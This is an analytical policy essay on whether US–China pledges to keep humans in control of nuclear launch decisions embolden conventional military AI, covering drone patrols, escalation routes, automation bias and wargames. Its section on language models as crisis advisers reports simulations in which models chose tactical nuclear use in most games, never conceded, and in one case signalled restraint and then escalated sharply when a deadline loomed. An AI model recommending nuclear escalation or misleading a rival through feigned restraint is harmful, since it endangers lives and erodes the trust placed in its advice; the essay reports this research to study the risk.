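On the day Trump and Xi discussed AI, they also met Vladimir Putin and issued a joint declaration with him that does not mention AI. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) has four points, on reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials, and nuclear weapons. On nuclear weapons, the leaders reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation.

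Russia, which has the most nuclear warheads, took part in neither the Lima statement nor the Shenzhen understanding. The risk dialogue could cover human control later, but the leaders set no date for it. Reuters reports that they announced no arms control talks, and that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration's decisions.

The sentence about nuclear war is also old. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on it in 1985, and the five nuclear powers on the UN Security Council repeated it on 3 January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. The 2022 statement did not prevent the invasion, but it did not cause it either, because Russian troops had already been massing near the border for months.

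### Where the line now runs

Between 2024 and 2026, American statements about what machines must not do alone broadened from using nuclear weapons to launching any major operation, and their wording became looser.

| Pledge | Required human role | What it applies to | Where the words come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, on nuclear use | Control | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Written accounts from both governments |
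| Lima, on military AI | None specified | Developing military AI | Written accounts from both governments |
| Shenzhen, by Bessent's account | Involvement | Launching a major military operation | An interview with one American official |
| Shenzhen, by the Chinese account | Control | AI in general | Xi's remarks, as reported by Xinhua |

A nuclear strike is surely a major military operation, so Bessent's version would apply to it too. For nuclear weapons, though, the Lima wording is still the stronger protection, because "control" is a stricter requirement than "involvement". Someone who only watches a screen and relays an order is involved, even if a machine made every choice that mattered.

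The line does not cover operations that neither government considers major, such as patrols, close surveillance, jamming, small cyberattacks and the harassment of ships. The stability–instability paradox is mostly about these acts. In major operations, the line also leaves out the advice a machine gives before the launch and what the machine does afterwards, because Bessent's clearest sentence concerns only the launch itself.

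Suppose a Chinese admiral approves a week of patrols by fifty AI-controlled drone boats around a disputed reef. The patrols probably do not count as major, and a human launched them anyway. On the third day, the boats' software classifies an approaching supply ship, escorted by an American destroyer, as a threat, and the boats move to block it. The promises made in Lima and Shenzhen would not require a human to approve that manoeuvre, even if both governments kept all of them.

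## Would the 2024 statement make conventional military AI seem safer?

A Chinese admiral who sends drone boats to a disputed reef breaks no promise made in Lima or Shenzhen, but might have sent them in any case. The Lima statement emboldened the admiral only if it made the patrol seem safer than it would have seemed before 16 November 2024. The argument that the statement has this effect, and that the result is dangerous, needs five premises:

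1. Leaders feared that AI might bring about a nuclear launch that nobody chose.
2. That fear restrained their use of conventional military AI.
3. The statement reduced the fear.
4. Leaders and commanders therefore use conventional military AI more freely.
5. The danger this adds is greater than the danger the statement removed.

Nobody appears to have published this argument in full, and no study has tested it. Writers who apply the stability–instability paradox to AI trace the false sense of safety to nuclear deterrence itself, not to an agreement. Johnson (2024), in *Revisiting the 'stability–instability paradox' in AI-enabled warfare*, argues that confidence in the nuclear stalemate tempts states into clashes, which AI-enabled weapons make harder to control. HCSS's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2025), a policy note from a think tank in The Hague, also holds that military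 AI has intensified the paradox.

Most critics of the Lima statement have called it too narrow rather than harmful. Three weeks after the meeting, Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, looked beyond the human role to other ways of managing AI risk in nuclear command. Sethi, in *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*, warns that AI opens new paths to unintended escalation despite the broad consensus on human control. Shanahan comes closest to the emboldenment argument. He finds the consensus encouraging but says it "overshadows" the harder problem of AI shaping what leaders believe during a crisis. His concern is misplaced attention, which is closer to complacency than to emboldenment.

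### The fear of a launch nobody chose

In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a Soviet warning centre, correctly judged that a report of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* suggests that an AI system might not have reached the same conclusion, since Soviet doctrine at the time probably called for immediate retaliation. A leader who is unsure how a rival's future AI warning system would handle a similar false alarm has reason to fear a launch that no human wanted.

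The feared outcome could come about without anyone planning it. Shanahan expects that without agreements or shared norms, states will become more likely to bring AI directly into nuclear command. He adds that merely believing a rival is considering less human oversight could be destabilising. The roundtable *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* lists miscalculation by machines, AI-induced accidents, the speed of AI-enabled warfare and the bypassing of human checks among the dangers that researchers have studied.

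People close to nuclear policy nonetheless seem to have thought an automated launch unlikely. Jake Sullivan saw no imminent risk of one, according to the White House transcript of his remarks in Lima. A year earlier, an expert quoted in Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) said that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree" that nobody wants AI-controlled nuclear weapons. Ford, who was performing the duties of the top arms control post at the US State Department in 2020, considers launch the decision leaders would be least willing to give a computer (*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, 2026).

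Ford allows an exception. Once an all-out nuclear war has begun, a government may try to destroy the enemy's remaining weapons before the enemy can fire them. Speed then matters more than judgement, so full automation has some logic. He doubts that a government would then care much about keeping to the Biden–Xi statement. But an admiral planning a peacetime patrol is unlikely to be thinking about how to fight a nuclear war that has already started.

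A weak form of the first premise is therefore true. Diplomats and specialists worried about automated launch as a long-term possibility, but no public record shows that a president or fleet commander expected it soon.

### What was holding conventional AI back

Fear of an automated nuclear launch restrains the use of conventional AI only if leaders think a conventional operation could trigger one. *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), by Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang, published by the Arms Control Association four days before the Lima meeting, describes part of how this could happen. China, Russia and the United States were installing AI decision support in their conventional and nuclear command systems, which are partly connected. A reconnaissance drone deep inside a rival's air defences could look like a strike weapon. If it accidentally damaged a nuclear missile launcher, the rival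 might think a larger attack had begun. A planner who believed that a machine would judge the evidence and could fire on its own would keep drones well away from such launchers.

In Klare and Liang's examples, however, the danger is usually that people misread the drone, perhaps on bad advice from software, and order a response. Those people remain in charge under the Lima statement. Even the Soviet Dead Hand system looked for signs of a nuclear explosion, so a stray drone could not have triggered it. After Lima, commanders still had the same good reason to keep drones away from nuclear launchers.

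The programmes show little sign of this fear. The United States set up Project Maven in 2017 to apply AI to drone video. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years to offset China's larger numbers of ships and missiles. In June 2024, five months before the statement, Admiral Samuel Paparo, the commander of American forces in the Pacific, told The Washington Post that if China, a nuclear rival, invaded Taiwan, he would use masses of drones to turn the strait into an "unmanned hellscape".

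China was moving in the same direction. Its 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent" warfare was on the horizon, and one of its military drones circled Taiwan in April 2023. Chinese companies displayed large new uncrewed aircraft and an uncrewed warship at the Zhuhai air show, which opened four days before the presidents met in Lima. Engineers must have started work on those machines years earlier.

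American programmes have grown since then. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the American military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star officer. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth presented it as a response to advances in drone warfare and AI-enabled targeting, and drew his main lesson from Ukraine. Drone swarms had also featured in fighting in the Middle East, and the military was worried about drone incursions at home. None of these reasons relates to the Lima statement. The Pentagon's difficulties were practical, mainly in buying and deploying cheap drones in large numbers.

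The rest of the reorganisation has followed quickly. *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Scanlon, 2026) describes a memo of 1 October ordering a new Army Futures and Autonomous Systems Command. Each of the other services will have its own component, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). A memo of 30 November set a date of 1 October 2027 for the joint command to begin operating. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the joint command's mission, which includes "winning the cost exchange". In drone warfare this usually means making the enemy spend more on shooting down a drone than the drone cost to build.

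Competition with China, the war in Ukraine and the low price of drones are enough to explain this growth. Both countries were already expanding their programmes before November 2024, so continued growth afterwards does not show that the statement emboldened them. That would require evidence that growth sped up because nuclear fears had eased, and nobody has shown this.

A defender of the argument can reply that fear restrains the use of weapons more than their purchase. A navy could buy a thousand drone boats and still keep them twenty miles from Chinese missile submarines. If American commanders moved the boats closer after Lima, or let the software choose its own course near Chinese ships, the second premise would have some support. Those orders are secret, so the reply shows only that the premise could be true despite the growth in programmes.

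### What one sentence could change

Americans could learn something about China from the statement. China had not signed the broader Seoul text, as Fortune (2024) reported, but it accepted a narrower version in Lima. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, writes that this took more than a year of negotiation. Chinese officials distrust American proposals for reducing risk, and Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere, so an agreement with Washington would separate Beijing slightly from Moscow. China's promise is easier to believe because it had these reasons not to make it.

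Still, China's new public position gave no information about how it would launch a missile. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) describes verifying limits on AI in this field as a daunting task even with highly intrusive inspections, and the Lima statement provides for no inspections. An American officer who suspected China of automating its forces could reasonably have remained suspicious.

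Chinese officers had even less reason to feel safer. The United States had already declared the same policy in 2022, and Sullivan admitted in Lima that he had no assurance Trump would carry the agreement forward. Beijing may also have doubted American motives. In *Triumph or Procrastination?* (Bresnick, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a set of comments on the September summit, Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University writes that China suspects the United States talks about AI safety to keep China in second place.

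The next sentence of the American account makes it even less likely that the statement would reassure anyone about drones. Biden and Xi urged prudence with military AI immediately after affirming human control of nuclear use, so anyone who took the first point seriously had also read the second. A warning about military AI seems unlikely to make it look safer, although the call for prudence forbids nothing and may carry less weight than a definite promise.

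In the same account, the White House said that high-level military contacts had resumed over the previous year, including talks between theatre commanders and meetings under the two countries' maritime safety agreement. This news might have calmed a naval commander more than the sentence about nuclear weapons. If American officers took more risks at sea in 2025, the contacts would be at least as good an explanation as that sentence, because they concerned ships.

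At least one published essay, AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, cites the statement and the American defence law passed a month later among the reasons not to expect an AI system to launch nuclear weapons. Its other main point is that nuclear use will always depend on human decisions about politics and war. A reader persuaded by both points would worry less about AI launching nuclear weapons, but would have no reason to think a clash at sea any safer.

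Sullivan does not seem to have become complacent either. In his 2026 article, he warns that AI-powered systems will be more likely to trigger a conflict inadvertently as the two militaries use more AI and make decisions faster. He promoted the statement, so if it did not reassure him about conventional military AI, it probably did not reassure many commanders.

### From feeling safer to using more AI

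If some commanders did feel safer, uncrewed vehicles would give them an easy way to act on that feeling. Ford quotes a Time article that calls sending an American warship through a Chinese blockade of Taiwan a "gutsy move", but says an uncrewed submersible "feels less confrontational". China might also feel freer to sink it. When a commander has no crew to lose, fear of escalation may be one of the few remaining reasons for caution, so a small reduction in that fear could affect drone operations more than crewed ones.

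But the Time article attributes the boldness to the submersible having no crew, which would make it feel less confrontational with or without a pledge about nuclear weapons. To attribute the boldness to the pledge, one would have to compare similar drone operations before and after it, or find a commander who mentioned it.

The Iran war, which began on 28 February 2026, is a striking recent example of the military use of AI. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Ford cites an estimate that an operator can approve up to 80 targets in an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. The United States used AI more freely in this war than it had when it set up the project.

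The American campaign against Iran is nevertheless poor evidence for the fourth premise. Iran has no nuclear weapons, so a statement agreed with China could not have made American leaders less afraid of Iranian nuclear retaliation. The speed of the campaign is better evidence of what the United States will do with AI when a rival cannot reply with nuclear weapons. Israel's campaign in Gaza, which began a year before the Lima statement, is similar evidence. Israel's Lavender program reportedly helped to produce a list of 37,000 human targets.

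Washington and Beijing also had strong reasons to use more AI, whatever they felt about nuclear risk. Bresnick writes that neither side wants to slow development and that Beijing is optimistic about managing the near-term risks. AsiaOne reports that, after Shenzhen, Bessent said the race for AI supremacy would not affect the understanding on human involvement, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead. If both governments were already moving about as fast as money and technology allowed, a pledge could have done little to speed them up.

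### Danger added and danger removed

The case for the fifth premise starts with the claim that conventional AI probably poses more nuclear risk than automated launch does. Conventional AI makes nuclear forces easier to find and may shorten the time for decisions. SIPRI warns that opaque recommendations can bias a leader towards acting. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* adds that commanders under pressure may receive algorithm-generated menus of options that could leave out other choices.

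Ford explains why better software may not solve this. Leaders at war with a nuclear power are playing two games at once: a conventional one, in which they try to win battles quickly, and a nuclear one, in which they try not to frighten the enemy into using its nuclear weapons. A command post that directs enemy aircraft is an excellent target in the conventional game, but it may be a terrible target in the nuclear game if it also controls missiles. Ford thinks AI could become very good at the conventional game, which depends largely on calculation. He doubts that anyone can automate the nuclear game, because it depends on the enemy's fears and values.

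If most of the nuclear danger comes from conventional operations, the break-even rule implies that even a small increase in those operations could outweigh the benefit of a pledge about launch decisions.

But leaders who judged that benefit correctly would become only slightly bolder. The five premises therefore fit together best if leaders had greatly overestimated the chance of an automated launch. That mistake would have helped by keeping drones away from warships until the pledge corrected it.

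This could happen, but it is an unlikely account of how people with access to nuclear intelligence would react. Sullivan, who had such access, considered the risk remote. The British members of parliament whom Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed did not see automated threats as significantly more prone to accidental nuclear use than other threats. Voters who have seen films about computers starting nuclear wars may have had an exaggerated fear, but they do not make operational decisions such as how close a drone boat sails to a frigate.

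Robert Jervis suggested why the offset might be large even among well-informed leaders. Johnson quotes Jervis's comparison with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If the cars have better brakes, the drivers go faster to be just as intimidating, so the game is no safer. Governments that want to frighten each other may likewise respond to a safer nuclear relationship by taking more risks elsewhere. They have a motive to do so because, as Ford observes, zero escalation risk would mean something like no deterrence.

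That comparison fits a government that deliberately creates danger, for example by sending drones at another country's fleet to make it withdraw, but it fits a surveillance patrol badly. A commander who wants photographs of a new destroyer gains nothing from frightening its crew, so has no reason to replace whatever danger the pledge removed.

The pledge may do more than prevent an unplanned automated launch. If Shanahan is right that mere suspicion of automation is destabilising, a credible promise helps even when the suspicion is false. The danger from conventional AI may also change, since the roundtable on strategic stability notes that the effects of AI integration may shift as people gain knowledge and experience. Nobody has reliably quantified any of these effects, so the fifth premise remains a guess. The second premise is still the weakest, because if fear was not restraining conventional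 AI, reducing that fear would not remove any restraint.

### Political cover and silence

A pledge about nuclear weapons could also weaken restraints on conventional AI without making anyone less afraid of nuclear war, for example by making military AI programmes easier for politicians to defend. A defence minister whose parliament is uneasy about autonomous weapons could tell a committee that the great powers have already dealt with the dangerous part by keeping machines away from nuclear weapons. The committee might then approve the drone budget, and neither it nor the minister would have to believe that war had become safer.

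This seems more plausible than the argument from nuclear fear because it works on people who know little about nuclear command. Shanahan's complaint that the consensus overshadows a harder problem is consistent with it. Bessent's interview is loosely consistent too, since he counted the Shenzhen understanding among the major achievements of Trump's trip and also argued for keeping the American lead in AI. But he justified that lead by citing cyberattacks that used Chinese models, and did not say that the understanding had made rapid development safe.

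The Lima statement seems to have had the opposite effect on specialists. Saltini and Pan, Shanahan, Sethi and Ford all used the agreement on human control as a starting point for discussing what it left out. An official who cited the pledge to avoid scrutiny from experts would probably face more questions.

The Autonomous Warfare Command may provide a test, since a new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress. Citing Lima or Shenzhen in response to questions about autonomy would be evidence that officials are using them as political cover. But officials may not need that cover because, according to Vincent, the November memo allows the defence secretary to delegate existing authorities if Congress does not pass the legislation.

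Officials might also read the statement's silence on conventional uses of AI as permission. A military lawyer might reason that the two presidents discussed military AI and ruled out only machine control of nuclear launches. The lawyer could then approve software that chooses which radars to jam. This reasoning would be harder to defend if the presidents had never discussed the subject, because their silence would then mean less.

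The presidents did ask for prudence. A lawyer can argue that a well-tested jamming program is prudent, but would have to make the case. National rules also still apply. An American commander's authority to use an autonomous weapon comes from Pentagon policy and the laws of war, and a summit statement that omits such weapons does not repeal either.

An earlier case suggests that governments do not automatically treat an omission as permission. In an endnote, Shanahan recalls that the original draft of an American-led declaration on military AI called for human control over nuclear decisions. The final version did not mention nuclear weapons. The United States still kept human control as its policy, and no government is known to have taken the deletion as permission to automate a launch. But nuclear launch is an easy case, because nobody wanted to automate it. Officials who want more freedom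 for drones have a stronger motive to read an omission that way.

### One collision in the Taiwan Strait

Suppose an uncrewed American boat is watching a Chinese naval exercise in the Taiwan Strait at night. A frigate turns, the boat's software misjudges the turn, and the two collide. The boat sinks and two Chinese sailors die. Comparing this accident with the same one in a world where Biden and Xi never discussed human control of nuclear weapons shows where the pledge could matter.

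| Moment | What the pledge could change |
|---|---|
| An American admiral decides how close the boat may go | The boat may go closer, if fear of an automated launch was keeping it back |
| The boat hits the frigate | Nothing |
| The frigate's captain decides whether it was an attack | Nothing |
| China moves some nuclear missile launchers as a precaution | The US president may worry slightly less that a machine controls them |
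| The president decides how to respond | Less worry could lead to patience or to a bolder reply |

From the bridge, a software error looks the same as a deliberate ramming, and the 2024 statement's promise about nuclear weapons does not help the captain tell them apart. A call from Washington might help, but Bresnick doubts that the new incident channel will be useful, because China has difficulty sharing information and communicating in a crisis.

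The pledge matters only once the launchers start to move. A president who believes that Xi personally controls them has a little more reason to wait for an explanation. The same belief could make the president more willing to send a destroyer to recover the wreck. Neither effect is likely to be large, since few American officials thought a machine controlled the launchers before the pledge.

Most of the possible harm comes earlier, when the admiral decides how close the boat may go and how often to send one. Suppose the admiral sends 100 close patrols a year, each with the same tiny chance of leading to nuclear war, and automated launch accounts for 5% of that chance, which is a generous estimate. If the pledge removes that 5%, 105 patrols would carry slightly less total danger than the original 100, but 106 would carry slightly more, so six extra patrols a year would be enough to make the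 pledge harmful.

Whether the admiral sends them depends on why there were only 100. If the navy had no more boats, or the admiral feared that China would capture them, the pledge doesn't affect the decision. If the reason was a general fear of nuclear war, each patrol now carries 5% less of that risk, and the admiral might add a few. Only an admiral whose main worry was a machine launching Chinese missiles would add many.

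Past incidents involving drones suggest that the baseline risk of escalation is low. In March 2023 a Russian fighter struck an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, and the drone crashed. The two governments blamed each other, but their defence ministers spoke by telephone the next day. In December 2016 a Chinese naval crew seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea, and China returned it five days later. Nobody died in either incident, however, and one that killed two sailors near Taiwan would be harder to settle.

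Johnson describes a much worse outcome in a fictional crisis set in 2030. At 6.30 one morning a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an autonomous Chinese vessel and sinks it. Both governments consult AI advisers that they rushed into service without fully testing. By 7.25 the White House has sent a bomber over the strait. At 7.50 Chinese leaders authorise a conventional strike that their system recommended, and five minutes later the American system recommends a limited nuclear response. The nuclear exchange that follows kills millions.

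Johnson offers the story as an illustration, not a prediction. In it, leaders authorise the nuclear exchange and neither side uses fully autonomous weapons, so both governments could have kept the Lima promise throughout. If nuclear danger in the strait comes mainly from bad advice to human leaders, as it does in the story, the 5% in the patrol example falls to almost nothing. Even one extra patrol that the admiral sent because of the pledge would then leave both countries in more danger than before.

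## Does conventional use of AI stay below the nuclear threshold?

An extra patrol adds little danger if clashes at sea almost never lead to nuclear use, but much more if they could easily do so. A promise of human control does not settle which is true. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. As in Johnson's fictional crisis, conventional AI could still contribute to a nuclear war without any of the seven breaking its word, by changing what a leader believes or how long they have to decide.

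### Four routes to a nuclear order

The most direct route across the nuclear threshold is through early warning. Engineers would have to train a missile-detection model on simulated attacks, because there are hardly any real ones. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz warns that this makes flaws more likely, and that an enemy or a third party might deceive the model.

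Conventional fighting makes a false alarm more dangerous even if the sensors are as reliable as before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of other days. A president who puts the chance of an attack on a quiet day at one in a thousand should raise that to about 9% after an alarm. Now suppose the two countries are fighting at sea, and AI tools that analyse intelligence have convinced the president that the chance is one in twenty. The same alarm should raise it to about 84%. If the tools had misread an ordinary troop movement and the alarm was also false, two separate errors that seemed to confirm each other would have led the president to believe an attack was very likely.

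Faster conventional operations could affect nuclear forces before a war begins. A government that expects to lose its command posts within hours might plan to launch as soon as its sensors report an attack, or let lower-ranking commanders fire if they lose contact with the capital. A human still decides in both cases, but has only minutes in the first and sees only part of the situation in the second. Horowitz notes that nuclear states already plan for sudden conventional defeat, so faster warfare might worsen an old problem without changing their plans much.

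Conventional strikes can also hit equipment that nuclear forces use. Suppose targeting software gives a high priority to a radio relay that directs enemy fighters, but its data do not show that the relay also carries orders to missile units. An officer approving 80 targets an hour, the estimated rate Ford cites for Maven, has 45 seconds to consider the relay and probably approves the strike. The enemy loses contact with some of its missiles and cannot tell whether the attacker intended this. Its leaders have to decide whether to use their remaining missiles before they lose those too. Nuclear use is still far from certain. In 2025, India struck Nur Khan air base, close to Pakistan's nuclear planners, without provoking it.

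The last route is tracking nuclear forces themselves. Drones could watch mobile missile launchers for long periods, while software combined their images with other intelligence almost immediately. Sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could report passing submarines. The US Office of Naval Research has tried to build ocean datasets and train software to track submarines better than people can.

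Tracking a launcher is much easier than destroying it. To destroy every launcher, an attacker has to follow them all at once, send their locations to its weapons and hit them before they move. With an independent 90% chance of success against each of 20 launchers, it would have only a 12% chance of destroying them all. Submarines are harder to track because underwater drones carry little power and communicate poorly.

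But the owner of the launchers does not know the attacker's chance of success and may fear that an attack would succeed. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) argues that states are more likely to accept risky automation when they fear losing the ability to retaliate. A state that falls behind in conventional AI may also rely more on its nuclear weapons.

Leaders who use conventional AI more freely because the nuclear balance seems stable can weaken that stability. For example, drones that follow missile submarines reduce confidence that the submarines would survive a first strike, and the nuclear balance depends on that confidence. In the near term, mistaken intelligence and strikes on equipment shared by conventional and nuclear forces are probably greater dangers, because they don't require a breakthrough in submarine tracking.

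### When people trust a machine too much

On each of these routes, a person could still intervene, as Petrov did in 1983 when he rejected the computer's warning. The main psychological obstacle is automation bias, which Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes as relying too heavily on a machine even when other evidence contradicts it.

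In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied who is most prone to trusting automation too much. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task of varying difficulty, with help from a person or an AI system described as either highly competent or less competent. In the published version, they report that people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most.

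Many presidents and ministers probably belong to the middle group, since they have had briefings on AI but have never tested a model themselves. They may still be more careful than the respondents, because Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier research in which people became more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rose, and no lives depended on the survey answers. The experiment also predates much of the public's experience with AI, which could have made some distrustful people overconfident and some overconfident people more careful.

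Professional training doesn't remove the problem. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) includes American air defence among its three case studies. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew fired, killing both airmen. A human was in the loop, but had very little time to decide and was working from the machine's wrong classification.

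### Losing a drone and losing a crew

Using uncrewed vehicles may make a clash more likely to end before either side faces a nuclear decision. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone in Turkish airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) tested whether the presence of a crew could explain such differences by randomly assigning 28 people with military experience to seven teams. Each team acted as planners at an American air operations centre and had 30 minutes to recommend a response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down a reconnaissance aircraft. For four teams the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone, and for the other three it was a crewed plane with four people on board.

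None of the four drone teams recommended a military strike, while all three of the other teams did. If three teams would have recommended strikes regardless of the type of aircraft, the chance of this exact split would be 1 in 35. The discussions also differed in tone. One player who had lost a drone joked about sending Katunia a bill, while an army colonel whose team had lost a crew said that "the gloves are off".

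The drone teams still worried about looking weak after the loss and proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts or a show of force. Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 American officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived.

This restraint could encourage more provocation. Lin-Greenberg reports that in another wargame, players were more likely to shoot down a rival's drone when they expected little retaliation. In a talk on an earlier stage of the *Game of Drones* research, Lin-Greenberg argued that drones make conflicts more frequent but less intense. Powell's model implies that a more stable nuclear balance should have almost the opposite effect, with fewer small clashes and more large wars. A government with both more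 drones and more confidence in nuclear stability might therefore fight more small clashes and more large wars.

Losing drones more often does not necessarily increase the overall danger. If losing a drone were one-tenth as likely to start a wider conflict as losing a crewed aircraft, a country could lose nine drones for every crewed aircraft it would otherwise have lost and still be slightly safer. Nobody knows the real ratio, and Lin-Greenberg warns that repeated losses could eventually provoke a stronger response.

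The result also applies only to the side that lost the drone. In the imagined collision in the Taiwan Strait, the United States loses a boat but China loses two sailors. China is in the position of the teams that lost a crew, so Lin-Greenberg's findings are no reason to expect a mild response from Beijing. The Predator had a remote pilot, so nobody in the games had to wonder whether software had chosen its course. The Americans in these games also faced a written scenario rather than an opponent who could retaliate.

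### Wargames with thinking machines

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame of a crisis between the United States and China involving AI and autonomous systems. The systems' speed led to escalation the players had not intended. To show resolve, players also changed how much autonomy they gave their machines, much as a government might raise its forces' alert level.

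Such signals are risky because a rival may misunderstand them. An admiral who lets drone boats fire without approval may want to look determined, but the other side may see this as preparation for an attack. The boats might then fire before anyone could explain. The researchers expected machines to be particularly bad at recognizing attempts to de-escalate, such as a ship slowing down to show it is not a threat.

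They also concluded that crewed systems may deter attacks better. This fits Lin-Greenberg's findings, because an attacker who expects a mild response to the loss of a drone has less to fear.

The RAND game was exploratory, so it shows that machine speed can cause unintended escalation but not how often it would. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reports later crisis simulations, from early 2023, that used random assignment and varied how much AI a rival great power had adopted. Players mostly tried to combine diplomacy, economic pressure and other tools, and the rival's level of AI adoption had no observable effect on their strategy.

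That result is mild evidence against the idea that AI agreements embolden states. If players react little to how much AI a rival has, a promise to limit one use of it may not change their behaviour much either. But the players could have overlooked a real danger, and their indifference to a rival's automation is not reassuring if the rival's drones can fire first.

### Language models as crisis advisers

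Language models could influence a nuclear decision by helping staff to assess a crisis or prepare options. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. On every turn, each side forecast the other's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could be anything from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons.

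| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached strategic nuclear threats | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 never chose it, but reached it twice through a rule that sometimes replaced a player's action with a more severe one. In one of those games, it ordered tactical strikes it described as "strictly limited" to military targets, and the rule turned them into all-out war. Only GPT-5.2 was informed that this was an accident. A real leader might likewise order a limited strike but be unable to convince the enemy that it was meant to stay limited.

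After a nuclear signal, threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model made a concession, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2's games without a deadline resemble emboldenment more closely. It usually signalled restraint and acted accordingly, so its opponents learned that they could escalate safely, and it lost every such game against another model. When a deadline made defeat otherwise certain, it became much more aggressive and won 75% of its games. Opponents that had relied on its earlier restraint were unprepared. Trusting a rival's restraint can therefore be dangerous if that restraint depends on circumstances that are about to change.

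The rules, however, favoured aggression. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side with enough territory won the game. A restrained player would therefore tend to lose to an aggressive one even if neither cared about reputation. Some players also read in their instructions that their opportunity might not come again.

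A reply to Payne on the defence website War on the Rocks describes further simulations in which the models had no set goals or menu of moves. The results suggested that a game's objectives, not the models' disposition, drive escalation. But the simulations covered only three cases with a few runs each, too few to decide between the two explanations or to show which rule change mattered.

Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and Scale AI, gave eight models 76 escalation scenarios, varied which nuclear-armed state each model was advising, and asked every question five times. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model. They chose actual nuclear use in less than 2%.

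The gap between 2% and Payne's 95% is partly because the first is a rate per answer and the second is a rate per game. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players made roughly 31 choices per game. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it at least once. The remaining difference probably reflects Payne's rules, the pressure that builds over a game and the different models. An adviser that rarely recommends nuclear use in a single answer could still recommend it at some point in a long crisis.

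How much the answers vary may matter more for real staff work than their average. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers could therefore ask the same model the same question, and one could tell the president that the analysis favoured a nuclear threat while the other reported that it favoured diplomacy. If only one officer asked, nobody would notice the inconsistency.

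Averaged across models, the rate of nuclear threats and use was also much higher when the model advised North Korea (31%) than when it advised the United States (10%). Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

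None of these simulations shows how likely a state is to use nuclear weapons. Models don't face the personal fears or political constraints that leaders do, and a president can reject a model's advice. Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison, so it is unclear whether experts would have been more consistent. An earlier study by Lamparth and others compared models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis and found that the models could be more aggressive. However, it tested models that are now old and gave them no nuclear options.

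The most useful next experiment would be to give some teams of officials a model's advice and others none, then compare their decisions. Without such a test, the simulations are good evidence that a model's advice can be erratic, but weak evidence that the advice would change what a government does.

### Information that can calm or alarm

Better information might prevent some of these dangers. Lin-Greenberg describes an argument by Mahnken, Sharp and Kim that drones can make a crisis more stable by revealing an opponent's preparations early. A government that sees troops gathering at a border can strengthen its defences, which may persuade the opponent not to attack. Drone images could also show that an alarming report was wrong and the troops had stayed in their barracks.

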